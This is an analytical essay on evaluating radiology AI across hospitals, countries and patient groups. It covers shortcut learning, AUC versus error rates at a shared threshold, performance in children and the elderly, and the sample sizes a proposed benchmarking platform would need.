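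The network could take the same shortcut because it could recognise the hospital. A version trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. The network also distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

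To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Overall prevalence was always 5%, and only the split between the hospitals varied. With 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals' images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on the training hospitals' images and 0.641 in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the AUC was on the training hospitals' images, but this gain did not carry over to Indiana.

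There were also real losses of accuracy between hospitals. The AUC of the model trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and the AUC of the NIH model fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. Some of the loss may come from differences in labels and patients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images was more likely than the labelling at the other two sites to count a pneumonia that the radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department for their X-ray, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

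A hospital would notice a much bigger change than these AUCs suggest. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that the model would catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the model trained at Mount Sinai had a false positive rate of 57% at Mount Sinai, 83% at NIH and 91% in Indiana. A 91% false positive rate makes the model useless for screening, even though its AUC in Indiana was not significantly lower than at Mount Sinai.

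The same score meant very different things at different hospitals. The calibration slope, which is 1 when a model's scores match the real probabilities, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 depending on where the researchers trained and tested the model. A product on sale would normally use one threshold everywhere, and at a fixed threshold, sensitivity could have changed drastically from one hospital to the next.

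### Tests across many countries

*Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chest X-ray models on nine datasets. Five were foundation models, which developers pretrain on large, varied data (here, X-rays paired with radiologists' reports) and then adapt to many tasks. The other three were older neural networks trained on labelled images. Six datasets are public and come mostly from the US, Spain, Vietnam and India. The other three are private collections from China that none of the models had been trained on.

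Six of the eight models scored higher on the Chinese images than on the public ones. MAVL, the best of them, had an average AUC of 0.95 in China and 0.82 on the public data, even though its training data included some of the same public collections, which should have given it an advantage there. The Chinese scores were probably higher because the test was easier. It covered four common findings, while the public test covered up to 37, some of them rare or vaguely defined. One of the Chinese datasets also contained only normal X-rays and X-rays showing a fracture or a collapsed lung, and it is easier to tell a collapsed lung from a normal chest than from the mixture of illnesses on a hospital ward.

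The test therefore cannot show how much accuracy changes from country to country, because that would require the same findings, defined in the same way, in each place. Xu and colleagues also averaged their main results over the public datasets, so those results do not include separate scores for Spain and Vietnam. The test is still good evidence that some models work well in a country that supplied none of their training images.

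X-Raydar, a model trained on 2.5 million British chest X-ray studies, did worst, with an average AUC of 0.49 on the public data and 0.36 in China. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its narrow training data. But a model that had failed to transfer would score about 0.5, and an AUC of 0.36 means that when X-Raydar scored a patient with a disease and a patient without it, it usually gave the sick patient the lower score. A mistake in preparing the images or reading the model's output seems to me a more likely explanation.

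The clearest drop in accuracy in the benchmark was between adults and children, not between countries. For pneumonia in Nanjing, the eight models' average AUC was 0.81 for adults and 0.57 for children. MAVL fell from 0.95 to 0.81, while ResNet, an older network, fell only from 0.95 to 0.91.

The test covering the most countries is *Performance of a complete AI radiographic suite across 258,373 X-rays* (2026), which evaluated AZmed's Rayvolve on images from 26 countries. Two readers marked each X-ray, and a third, more senior reader settled disagreements. Axis Imaging News reports that the images came from 100 medical centres and that the senior author works for SimonMed, a US chain of imaging centres that has been an AZmed customer since 2023. SimonMed (2026) says it led the study.

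| Part of the software | X-rays | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones and joints (AZtrauma) | 195,706 | 98.3% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Chest (AZchest) | 61,418 | 97.8% | 96.7% | 87.9% |

The abstract reports no significant drop in any group by age, sex or country, but gives no figures by country. Sultan and colleagues do, for a newer version of the same software on 21,581 X-rays from 20 countries. AZmed funded their study too, and one of the authors is an employee. These are some of the 20:

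| Country | Bones and joints: AUC | Bones and joints: sensitivity | Chest: AUC | Chest: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 94.0% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| France | 96.4% | 94.6% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Germany | 98.5% | 98.7% | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| India | 97.0% | 93.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Italy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| Morocco | 97.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| Portugal | 98.7% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
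| Spain | 97.7% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| United States | 98.2% | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% |

The software scores highly in every country. However, the confidence intervals of the countries furthest apart do not overlap, although Sultan and colleagues cite overlapping intervals as evidence that the software is stable across countries. For chest X-rays, the interval for the AUC is 92.2–95.3% in Italy and 97.4–98.8% in Spain. The software missed about 8% of the chest findings in Italy and 2% in Spain. Chance alone would produce some spread among 20 countries, but probably not a gap this wide.

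The list also has no country in sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the tuberculosis cases came from India, so the strong tuberculosis result is largely about India.

Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes an independent test in which Ina Luiken of the Technical University of Munich and her colleagues ran three commercial fracture detectors on X-rays of 1,037 adults. One of them, Rayvolve, found 79.5% of the fractures, much lower than the 98.7% sensitivity for bones and joints in the German images of Sultan and colleagues.

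Rayvolve's AUCs of 84.9% in Munich and 98.5% on AZmed's German images are not comparable. The Munich figure is the average of Rayvolve's sensitivity (79.5%) and specificity (90.3%), so it comes from a single threshold rather than the full curve. Calculated the same way, AZmed's German figure would be about 93%, which narrows the gap from about 14 percentage points to 8.

The difference in sensitivity is still large, and some of it probably comes from the reference standard. AZmed's readers saw only the X-ray, while the Munich team used the radiologist's verified report or a CT scan that settled the question. A CT scan can show a fracture that no reader could have found on the X-ray, and this counts as a miss for the AI. The patients, the types of fracture and possibly the software version also differed. The Munich result shows that the 98.7% figure for Germany is a poor guide to the software's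 performance at a particular German hospital, though it doesn't prove that AZmed's figures are wrong.

### Country or hospital

Belgium's score for bones and joints is the lowest in the study by Sultan and colleagues, but its chest score is one of the higher ones. Germany is the other way round. It would be odd for a country's patients or health system to make only chest X-rays hard for the software in one country and only bone X-rays hard in another. The 20 countries had 52 centres between them, fewer than three each on average, so a country's score may mostly reflect which centres took part.

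A second fracture detector, RBfracture, points the same way. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026), a team from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam tested it on 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Its sensitivity was between 80% and 86% at all three. In the Munich test it was 60.9%. The difference between two tests in Germany was therefore at least 19 percentage points, and the difference between three countries was six. (The Munich test also covered more parts of the body, so this is not a clean comparison either.)

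Accuracy can change even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on test images from the first set of patients, who came in up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. That fall is larger than either of the losses between Mount Sinai and NIH.

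Whether a score by country is useful depends on how much accuracy varies between countries compared with how much it varies between hospitals in the same country. Call these two standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_H$. Suppose that a hospital in Ghana wants to predict the AI's sensitivity on its own patients. It could use the average of $n$ other Ghanaian hospitals, or the average of a very large number of hospitals around the world. The expected squared errors are

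$$E_{\text{country}} = \sigma_H^2 + \frac{\sigma_H^2}{n} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{global}} = \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_C^2$$

so the country score is the better guide only if $n > \sigma_H^2/\sigma_C^2$.

If sensitivity varies by 6 percentage points between hospitals and by 2 between countries, the platform needs more than nine Ghanaian hospitals before the Ghanaian score predicts sensitivity at another Ghanaian hospital better than the global score does. With three, the typical error is 6.9 points for the country score and 6.3 for the global score. If sensitivity instead varies by 2 points between hospitals and by 6 between countries, one Ghanaian hospital is enough. None of these studies shows which case is closer to the truth, because the Rotterdam team had one hospital per country and Sultan and colleagues published scores by country but not by centre. The platform could easily show this by also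 reporting scores for each facility.

The proposed location scores also widen outwards from the developer's own country. The AZmed results don't support this design, because they show no pattern of accuracy falling with distance from Paris, where the company is based. In the five larger countries that border France (Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland), the average AUC for chest X-rays was 96.5%. In Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and the US it was 97.4%. For bones and joints, the average was 96.7% in the neighbouring countries and 96.5% in the more distant ones. Ten countries scored higher than France for bones and joints, and nine scored lower.

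One product is not much evidence, and a company that trains on images from many countries hardly has a home country in this sense. Still, an AI's accuracy depends on scanners, patients and labels, and these do not follow national borders. A busy public hospital in Accra may have more in common with one in Manila than with a private clinic across town. Scores from places with similar scanners, a similar share of inpatients and similar disease prevalence would be more useful to a hospital than scores grouped by country.

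### Local validation instead of a shared test

The variation between hospitals leads to the most serious objection to the platform. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that testing a model on other hospitals' data cannot establish that it will be safe or useful in a particular hospital. Researchers usually pick external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. Patients and equipment change over time. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which tests on stored images cannot measure.

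One proposal is to test the model at each hospital before it is used, and repeatedly afterwards. The hospital first runs the model on past cases. Then it runs the model in "silent mode", where the software analyses new patients' images but staff don't act on the results, and compares the output with the eventual diagnoses. The developer can use these data to fine-tune the model to the hospital before staff rely on it. Software companies already monitor and update their machine learning models in this way.

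Youssef and colleagues' argument is a little weaker for radiology. Their main examples are models that predict sepsis or readmission to hospital, which can depend on how a hospital organises its care as well as on the patient's body. They say that a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious. A broken wrist looks much the same in all three cities, so it is reasonable to expect the accuracy of an AI that reads X-rays to carry over better. But this has limits, because the Mount Sinai images carried traces of the department and its scanner that the network could detect perfectly.

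Replacing shared tests altogether with local ones would be a mistake, though. A hospital choosing among a dozen chest X-ray products cannot run all of them in silent mode for months, and a shared test would help it draw up a shortlist. Local tests also need cases and people to label them, and the places with the least evidence about AI are the least able to run such tests. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day, with tuberculosis in 1.2% of them, needs more than five months to collect 100 cases. In Liberia, two radiologists would have to mark the results for the whole country.

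A local result is also hard to interpret alone. At one of the three hospitals in the Rotterdam study, RBfracture found only 75% of the wrist, hand and finger fractures, compared with 91% and 94% at the other two. Something at the first hospital was therefore probably causing the problem and might be fixable. With only its own result, that hospital might have concluded that such fractures are difficult for AI. The problem was not visible in the overall scores, which did not differ significantly between the three hospitals.

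Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that one good external result does not prove that a model works, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. Youssef and colleagues, who cite the paper, made a similar argument eight months later but drew a different conclusion. Van Calster and colleagues want more and better validation studies to measure how much performance varies, along with monitoring and updating of the models in use. On this view, a shared platform should publish the spread of results between hospitals, so that the next hospital can judge how far its own result might be from the average.

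I find this more convincing than replacement, but Youssef and colleagues are right that a test has to be repeated. The fall from 0.76 to 0.67 in the COVID-19 study shows that platform scores need dates and that the platform needs new images to keep them current. Local tuning is also a problem, because once a developer has adapted its model to a hospital, the platform score describes a version that the hospital no longer uses.

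Researchers do not yet know how much local calibration improves fracture detection. The Rotterdam researchers plan to compare RBfracture's performance before and after local calibration, and to work out how hospitals could monitor it continuously.

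## Differences in accuracy by sex and age

The proposal's second premise is that separate scores for groups of patients reveal differences that an average hides. Averages can hide differences, but which ones separate scores reveal depends on the score. For combinations such as men under 40, the platform would report only the AUC. A 2026 test of 117 chest X-ray models found that AUCs for men and women in the same hospital were usually similar, but error rates often differed. AUCs often do differ by age, most of all between adults and children.

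### Equal AUCs, unequal errors

A model can do worse for a group of patients in two ways. It may separate the group's sick and healthy patients less well, which lowers the AUC. Or its scores may be higher or lower for the group overall, so that a shared decision threshold gives the group different error rates even though the AUC is the same as for other groups.

Take two groups, A and B, whose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the mean score is 0 for patients without the finding and 2 for patients with it. In group B, everyone scores half a point higher, so the means are 0.5 and 2.5. The distance between the means is 2 in both groups, which gives both the same AUC:

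$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the threshold is 1 for everyone and each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the finding.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% |
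| Missed cases | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 143 | 278 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 25% |

Group B gets almost twice as many false alarms, but the AI misses more than twice as many cases in group A, so it isn't obvious which group is worse off. Raising the threshold to 1.5 for group B would give it the same error rates as group A without changing the model. Changing the threshold can't fix a lower AUC, because a model that ranks a group's images less well needs better training.

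The proposal's AUC tables would show 0.92 for both groups, and the two ROC curves would be identical. The platform would also report accuracy for each gender and age group. Accuracy would differ between the two groups by an amount that depends on the share of patients in the test set who have the finding. If 10% have it, accuracy is 84% in group A and 72% in group B. If half have it, accuracy is 84% in group A and 81% in group B. If 62% have it, accuracy is the same in both groups.

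A shift in scores also matters when software has no threshold and only sorts the radiologist's queue by score. If we pick a random sick patient from A and a random healthy patient from B, the healthy one goes first 14% of the time, compared with 4% when the sick patient is from B and the healthy one is from A. Calculating an AUC for each group can't detect this difference because it never compares patients from different groups.

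### What happened in 133 models

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which of the two problems real models have. They took 13 public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on their outputs for each finding. Combining nine encoders with 13 chest X-ray findings gave 117 models. Another 16 models were trained to detect skin cancer in photographs or glaucoma in retinal images. The 702,206 images came from ten public datasets.

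The researchers set one threshold for each model so that it caught 80% of the cases in a separate validation set, and they used that threshold for every group and hospital. For each model, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest values. They redrew the test patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

These are the numbers of chest X-ray models with a statistically significant gap between patients of the same hospital:

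| Groups compared | Dataset | Gap in AUC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | MIMIC-CXR (US) | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 |
| Race | CheXpert (US) | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Sex | MIMIC-CXR (US) | 0 of 117 | 93 of 117 |
| Sex | CheXpert (US) | 0 of 117 | 55 of 117 |
| Sex | NIH (US) | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| Sex | PadChest (Spain) | 8 of 54 | 46 of 54 |
| Sex | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
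| Age | Average over the datasets | 64 of 117 | 116 of 117 |

The race gaps were large enough to matter in a clinic. In the median MIMIC-CXR model, the race group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. In CheXpert, the difference was 6. The exceptions on sex were limited. Seven of the eight PadChest models with an AUC gap between the sexes were for cardiomegaly, and all seven had a higher AUC for women than for men, by 0.023 to 0.036.

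Groups with fewer false positives usually had more missed cases. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 in 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 in 100 for White patients. They caught 50% of the findings in the Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in the White patients. Comparing false positive rates alone would make the Hispanic or Latino patients look better served. The sex with the lower false positive rate also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, compared with about 59 expected by chance.

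Pooling the chest X-rays from all the hospitals gave 40 of the 117 models a significant race gap in AUC, but none had one within either US hospital that recorded race. All the Hispanic patients and three-quarters of the Black patients in the test came from MIMIC-CXR, while three-quarters of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals. The proposed platform's global scores would have the same weakness. If most of its images of old women came from one clinic with old scanners, the score for old women would partly reflect conditions at that clinic.

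The cause of the gaps in error rates is still unclear. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders in different ways, some on data with equal numbers from each race category, and also used an untrained encoder with random weights. The median gap in false positive rate between races was 9.6 points with race-balanced pretraining, 9.3 with random weights and 9.2 with the original public encoders, so the choice of encoder probably isn't the main cause. The training data could still contribute, because the researchers always trained the final classifier on the ordinary, unbalanced images.

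The same contrast appeared in nine earlier studies that covered six types of medical image and had published enough figures to check. At most one of 34 differences in AUC between patient groups was larger than chance would explain, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate.

The study's main weakness is its low power to detect differences in AUC. In MIMIC-CXR, the median race gap in AUC was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before the correction for testing many models. When the researchers added noise to one group's scores, so that the typical gap reached 0.042, their test detected it only about a quarter of the time. Real gaps of several hundredths could therefore have gone undetected. The models were also simple classifiers, not commercial products, and race was available only for two American hospitals. Two of the encoders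 had been trained on many of the test images, though leaving them out didn't change the main result.

### Earlier work on underdiagnosis and unbalanced training

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models were more likely to label sick patients as free of disease when the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. This became known as underdiagnosis bias. Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that in MIMIC-CXR the rate of this error differed by 12 percentage points between groups defined by combined race and sex, while chance would account for about 2 points.

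These were error rates at a shared threshold, so they are consistent with the newer results. Bernhardt and colleagues soon questioned the cause of the gaps, pointing out that disease prevalence and label quality also differ between groups. Mukherjee and colleagues made a similar point about confounding factors. Glocker and colleagues then adjusted the test sets for imbalances in age, prevalence and race, which shrank some of the gaps. In their models, the AUC differed between races by only 0.01 or 0.02.

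In 2024, William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute reduced the underdiagnosis gap between races by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front of the patient and from the back. A hospital could do this without recording anyone's race.

Unbalanced training data can cause the other problem, poor ranking. Larrazabal and colleagues showed in 2020 that models trained mostly on one sex rank images of the other sex less well. AUC gaps by sex were rare in the 2026 test, but its chest X-ray datasets contain nearly as many women as men (18,289 and 19,552 test patients), so the two results are compatible. A company's model trained on unbalanced data could still have the problem, and calculating the AUC for each sex would reveal it.

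How much the training mix matters also depends on the type of model. Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, trained software to outline a small structure deep in the brain, using images from only one group at a time (Black women, Black men, White women or White men). Two of the four methods did noticeably better on patients of the race they had trained on. A third, nnU-Net, did about equally well on everyone. The training sets had at most 33 images, so this is a test of an extreme case. An expert working by hand found volume differences between men and women and between races. The software's results also showed the sex differences, but the race differences disappeared in all but one of the models.

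According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that models corrected to treat groups fairly on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. This is one of the best arguments for a shared platform, because a developer that tests its correction only on its own data could truthfully report equal error rates that don't hold at another hospital.

### Age gaps among adults

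*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps by age than by sex in classifiers for chest X-rays and brain MRI. The average gap was 17 percentage points between older and younger patients, 7 between races and 5 between the sexes. Each gap is the difference between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate, whichever was larger.

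In their main experiment, the AUC again stayed steady while the errors changed. They added noise to the images, as a lower radiation dose or a faster scan would, and cleaned them up with AI before classifying them. The average AUC for chest X-rays moved by only about 1%, but the gap between the sexes grew by a median of 24% of its original size. Of the 36 combinations of finding and clean-up method, eight showed a significant change by sex, all for the worse. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, but hospitals increasingly use such clean-up software, so a gap measured on a platform's stored images may not match the gap in a hospital that processes its images differently.

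A breakdown from *CLARiTy* (2025), a chest X-ray model tested on 25,595 NIH images, gives AUCs by age for its lower-resolution version:

| Patients | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,595 | 0.808 |
| Women | 10,714 | 0.806 |
| Men | 14,881 | 0.809 |
| Under 40 | 8,411 | 0.749 |
| 40–59 | 11,222 | 0.805 |
| 60–74 | 5,412 | 0.795 |
| 75 and over | 550 | 0.798 |

The AI is almost equally accurate for both sexes and least accurate for the youngest adults, whose age band includes any children in the dataset. The AUC for all patients together is higher than the AUC in any of the four age bands. As with the mixed hospitals in the 2018 pneumonia study, the overall AUC includes pairs of patients from different groups, which are easier to rank correctly if older patients are more often sick and the model has picked up signs of age. A platform user who compared each age group with the overall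 AUC could therefore conclude that the AI was failing every group, so it makes more sense to compare the groups with each other.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports systematic differences in accuracy by both sex and age, with worse results for younger and older patients.

Differences in age can also explain gaps between other groups of patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant gaps in AUC between patients with different types of health insurance in 59 of their 117 models. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the X-rays from people on Medicare, the US programme mainly for the elderly, but only 28% of those from people on Medicaid. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, none of the insurance gaps in AUC remained significant. Akogo's group was therefore right to want scores for gender within each age group,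 because if the women in a test set are older than the men, age may explain a gap between the sexes.

For some tasks, the type of illness affects accuracy more than sex or age does. In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI in several hundred patients. The outlines scored slightly better for men than for women, by 0.13 of a standard deviation for the whole tumour, and age made little consistent difference. The type of tumour changed the score for one part of the outline by 1.37 standard deviations. Breaking down results only by sex and age would miss the main reason accuracy varies between patients.

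### Children

Developers train most radiology AI on adults, and few products are approved for children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* counted 42 devices labelled for patients under 18 (4.4% of the total), including 18 in radiology. But hospitals can run adult software on a child's scan, and the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that adult-trained triage tools could move children's scans with important findings down the queue.

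AI trained on adults can misread children's images because children's anatomy differs. For example, the thymus, a gland that is large in early childhood, can look like an enlarged heart on an X-ray. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran adult-trained AI on children's images without adapting it, and 18 found that it did worse. For lung nodules on CT, sensitivity fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. Results were worst in children aged two and under for every type of task. The evidence base is small, as the 20 studies covered only 16 groups of patients, many of them from a single hospital.

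In *From Adults to Children*, a more systematic comparison, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight models on Vietnamese adults' chest X-rays and tested them on Vietnamese adults and children. Every model's AUC was 10 to 41 points lower (out of 100) on the children. The best model, RAD-DINO, fell from about 92 to 79. Results on adults predicted results on children poorly. Two models with similar adult AUCs, 83 and 85, scored 57 and 75 on children.

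Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the adults and children came from different datasets and their X-rays were labelled differently. In the adult training images, a finding counted as present if any one of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. Some findings were also rare in the children. As with countries, the cleanest test would use children and adults from the same hospitals, with the same radiologists labelling the images.

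Some of the loss in accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold rather than poor ranking. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product with European approval for patients aged 14 and over, on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg. The AUC was an excellent 0.94. The software scores each image from 0 to 100 and calls it positive at 15, a threshold that Lunit chose for adults. In the children, the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 44.5.

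| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 200 children with a finding | False alarms, of 758 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (for adults) | 87.5% | 82.3% | 25 | 134 |
| 44.5 (for these children) | 80.0% | 92.4% | 40 | about 58 |

The new threshold removes more than half of the false alarms, but at the price of 15 more missed children. Whether that is an improvement is a clinical judgment. The sum of sensitivity and specificity also ignores how many children are sick. And the researchers chose the threshold on the same children they scored it on, so it would probably do a little less well on others. (Lunit is among the authors' affiliations, though the paper states that the company had no part in the design or analysis.)

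The AI was less accurate in the younger children in the study, with an AUC of 0.91 at ages 2 to 6 compared with 0.96 at ages 7 to 14. At the adult threshold, it detected 88% of the findings in the younger group and 86% in the older group, but its false positive rate was 26% in the younger group and 10% in the older group.

The proposal doesn't specify its age groups. A single group for everyone under 18 would average results for two-year-olds with results for 17-year-olds, whose chest X-rays are nearly the same as adults'. On this evidence, the platform should at least separate children under two, those aged two to six, and those aged seven and over. It should also show the ages for which a regulator has approved the product, so that users don't assume a good score in children means it is approved for them.

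### Patients over 80

Much less is known about the very old. Lotfinia and colleagues found gaps in accuracy between age groups, one of which was patients aged 80 and over. But their tests compared the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, and don't show that accuracy was lowest for the oldest patients. The CLARiTy model was about as accurate for patients aged 75 and over as for those aged 60 to 74, but the older group had only 550 images.

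There is evidence that X-ray labels are less accurate for older patients. Researchers often label large collections of X-rays with software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four such tools, including ChatGPT-4, against three radiologists' answers on 692 cases from MIMIC and 3,665 from Indiana University. The error rates of all four differed significantly between age groups. EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation* reports that the average error rate was highest in patients over 80, at 15.8%.

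Wrong labels in the test set make a good AI look bad. Suppose an AI has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in patients over 80, that 30% of them have the finding, and that 16% of the labels are wrong, at random and in both directions. The share of cases labelled positive that the AI also calls positive is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.84 \times 0.85 + 0.7 \times 0.16 \times 0.10}{0.3 \times 0.84 + 0.7 \times 0.16} \approx 0.62$$

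The platform would report a sensitivity of 62%, which would count errors in the labels as errors by the AI. This is a real risk because software of this kind produced most of the labels in the three public collections that Akogo's group planned to start with. Radiologists would need to check the labels for patients over 80 before the platform published a score for that age group.

### Race, which the proposal leaves out

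In its summary of Gichoya's work, ITU recommends that medical imaging datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible, which the platform would not do. Results beyond chest X-rays strengthen the case for including it. Models also recognised race from hand and neck X-rays, chest CT and mammograms, with an average AUC of 0.885 on images from outside the training hospitals. Patients' body mass index (AUC 0.55) and diagnoses (0.56) predicted race hardly better than guessing. The researchers could also predict race, with an AUC of 0.85, from the internal output of networks trained for other purposes, such as detecting disease.

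A model may be able to use race without doing so, or without this causing its errors. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on radiology reports with all mentions of race and sex removed, and others on reports that began by stating both. The median race gap in false positive rate was 9.2 percentage points for the first group and 10.2 for the second, so telling the encoder the patient's race made very little difference. Whatever its cause, the gap appeared in nearly every model, and a platform that doesn't record race could not have found it.

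Racial categories differ between countries, which remains the best argument against a race column, and records can differ even within one country. MIMIC-CXR lists Hispanic or Latino as a race, while a retinal dataset from Harvard records it separately as an ethnicity. A MIMIC patient's recorded race may also differ between admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues used whichever race appeared most often. The chest X-ray datasets they used from Spain and Vietnam were released without race data. In Ghana, the American categories would put almost everyone in the same group, and a score for "Black patients worldwide" would mix people who may have little in common medically or socially.

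This is a good reason not to publish a global score by race, but a weaker reason not to record race, because the useful comparison is between patients of the same hospital, whose records follow the same rules. Each facility could submit the categories it already uses, if local law allows, and the platform could report gaps in accuracy within that facility. Facilities without such records would leave the column empty.

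### What to report for each group

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) offers a useful precedent. It gives each group's AUC and then scores the group twice, once at a threshold chosen for that group and once at a single threshold for everyone. A platform that did the same could distinguish the two problems:

| Reported for each group | What it is for |
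|---|---|
| AUC | Shows whether the AI ranks this group's images less well |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate at the product's own threshold | Shows the errors that patients in the group would actually experience |
| False positive rate at the threshold that gives the group the same sensitivity as all patients | Shows whether moving the threshold would close the gap |
| Numbers of patients with and without the finding | Helps to show whether chance could explain the gap |

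For groups A and B, the second row would show the difference and the third would show that a new threshold removes it. Sensitivity and false positive rate have to be reported together, because a group that does better on one may do worse on the other. For software that outlines or measures structures, the equivalent is its usual score for each group, along with whether its measurements tend to be too high or too low.

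These figures should be calculated separately for each hospital before they are averaged, and the scores for men and women within age bands. This requires no more images than already proposed, but the answer file would have to change so that developers submit graded scores and their own threshold.

If testing on the platform shows a threshold gap between groups, the hospital still has to decide whether to use different thresholds. A separate threshold for young children is easy to defend, since the patient's age is on file and much of medicine already uses separate limits for children. Separate thresholds by race are harder to defend and would require the software to know the patient's race, so Lotter's approach of adjusting for how the X-ray was taken is a better place to start. Equal error rates are not automatically better for patients. Raising group B's threshold to match group A's would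 halve false alarms in group B, but the AI would miss 16 of the group's 100 sick patients instead of 7.

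## Sample sizes, small groups and rare cases

Separate scores are only useful if each group has enough patients. The proposal's third premise is that a platform can sample the groups and the edge cases well enough to measure them, but Akogo's group gave no numbers to support this. A rough calculation supports the premise for men and women, broad age bands and common findings, but not for combinations such as women over 80 in Ghana. Rare cases need their own test set.

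### How quickly the groups multiply

A platform covering ten countries, two sexes and five age bands would have 100 subgroups for each condition. To include 100 patients with the condition in every subgroup, the test set would need 10,000 such patients. At a prevalence of 5%, finding them would take about 200,000 consecutive images.

| Scores reported by | Groups | Positives, at 100 per group | Consecutive images at 5% prevalence |
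|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Age band | 5 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Country | 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Country and age band | 50 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Country, sex and age band | 100 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Akogo's group wanted to combine only two attributes at a time, so 100,000 images would do for its version.

These totals assume that patients are spread evenly over the cells, which they never are. If women over 80 make up 3% of a country's chest X-rays, collecting 2,000 of them (for 100 positives) means going through about 67,000 images from that country, or 670,000 from all ten. Older patients tend to have more disease, so their positives are easier to find, but positives are scarce among the young. The 12 chest conditions could share the same images, but the collection would have to be large enough for the rarest one. At a prevalence of 1%, the total in the bottom row of the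 table rises to a million images.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't require the natural mix of sick and healthy patients, so the platform could take 100 positives and 100 negatives for each cell and ask its experts to read 20,000 images instead of 200,000. Someone still has to find the positives in the larger set, but a hospital can do much of that by searching its old reports.

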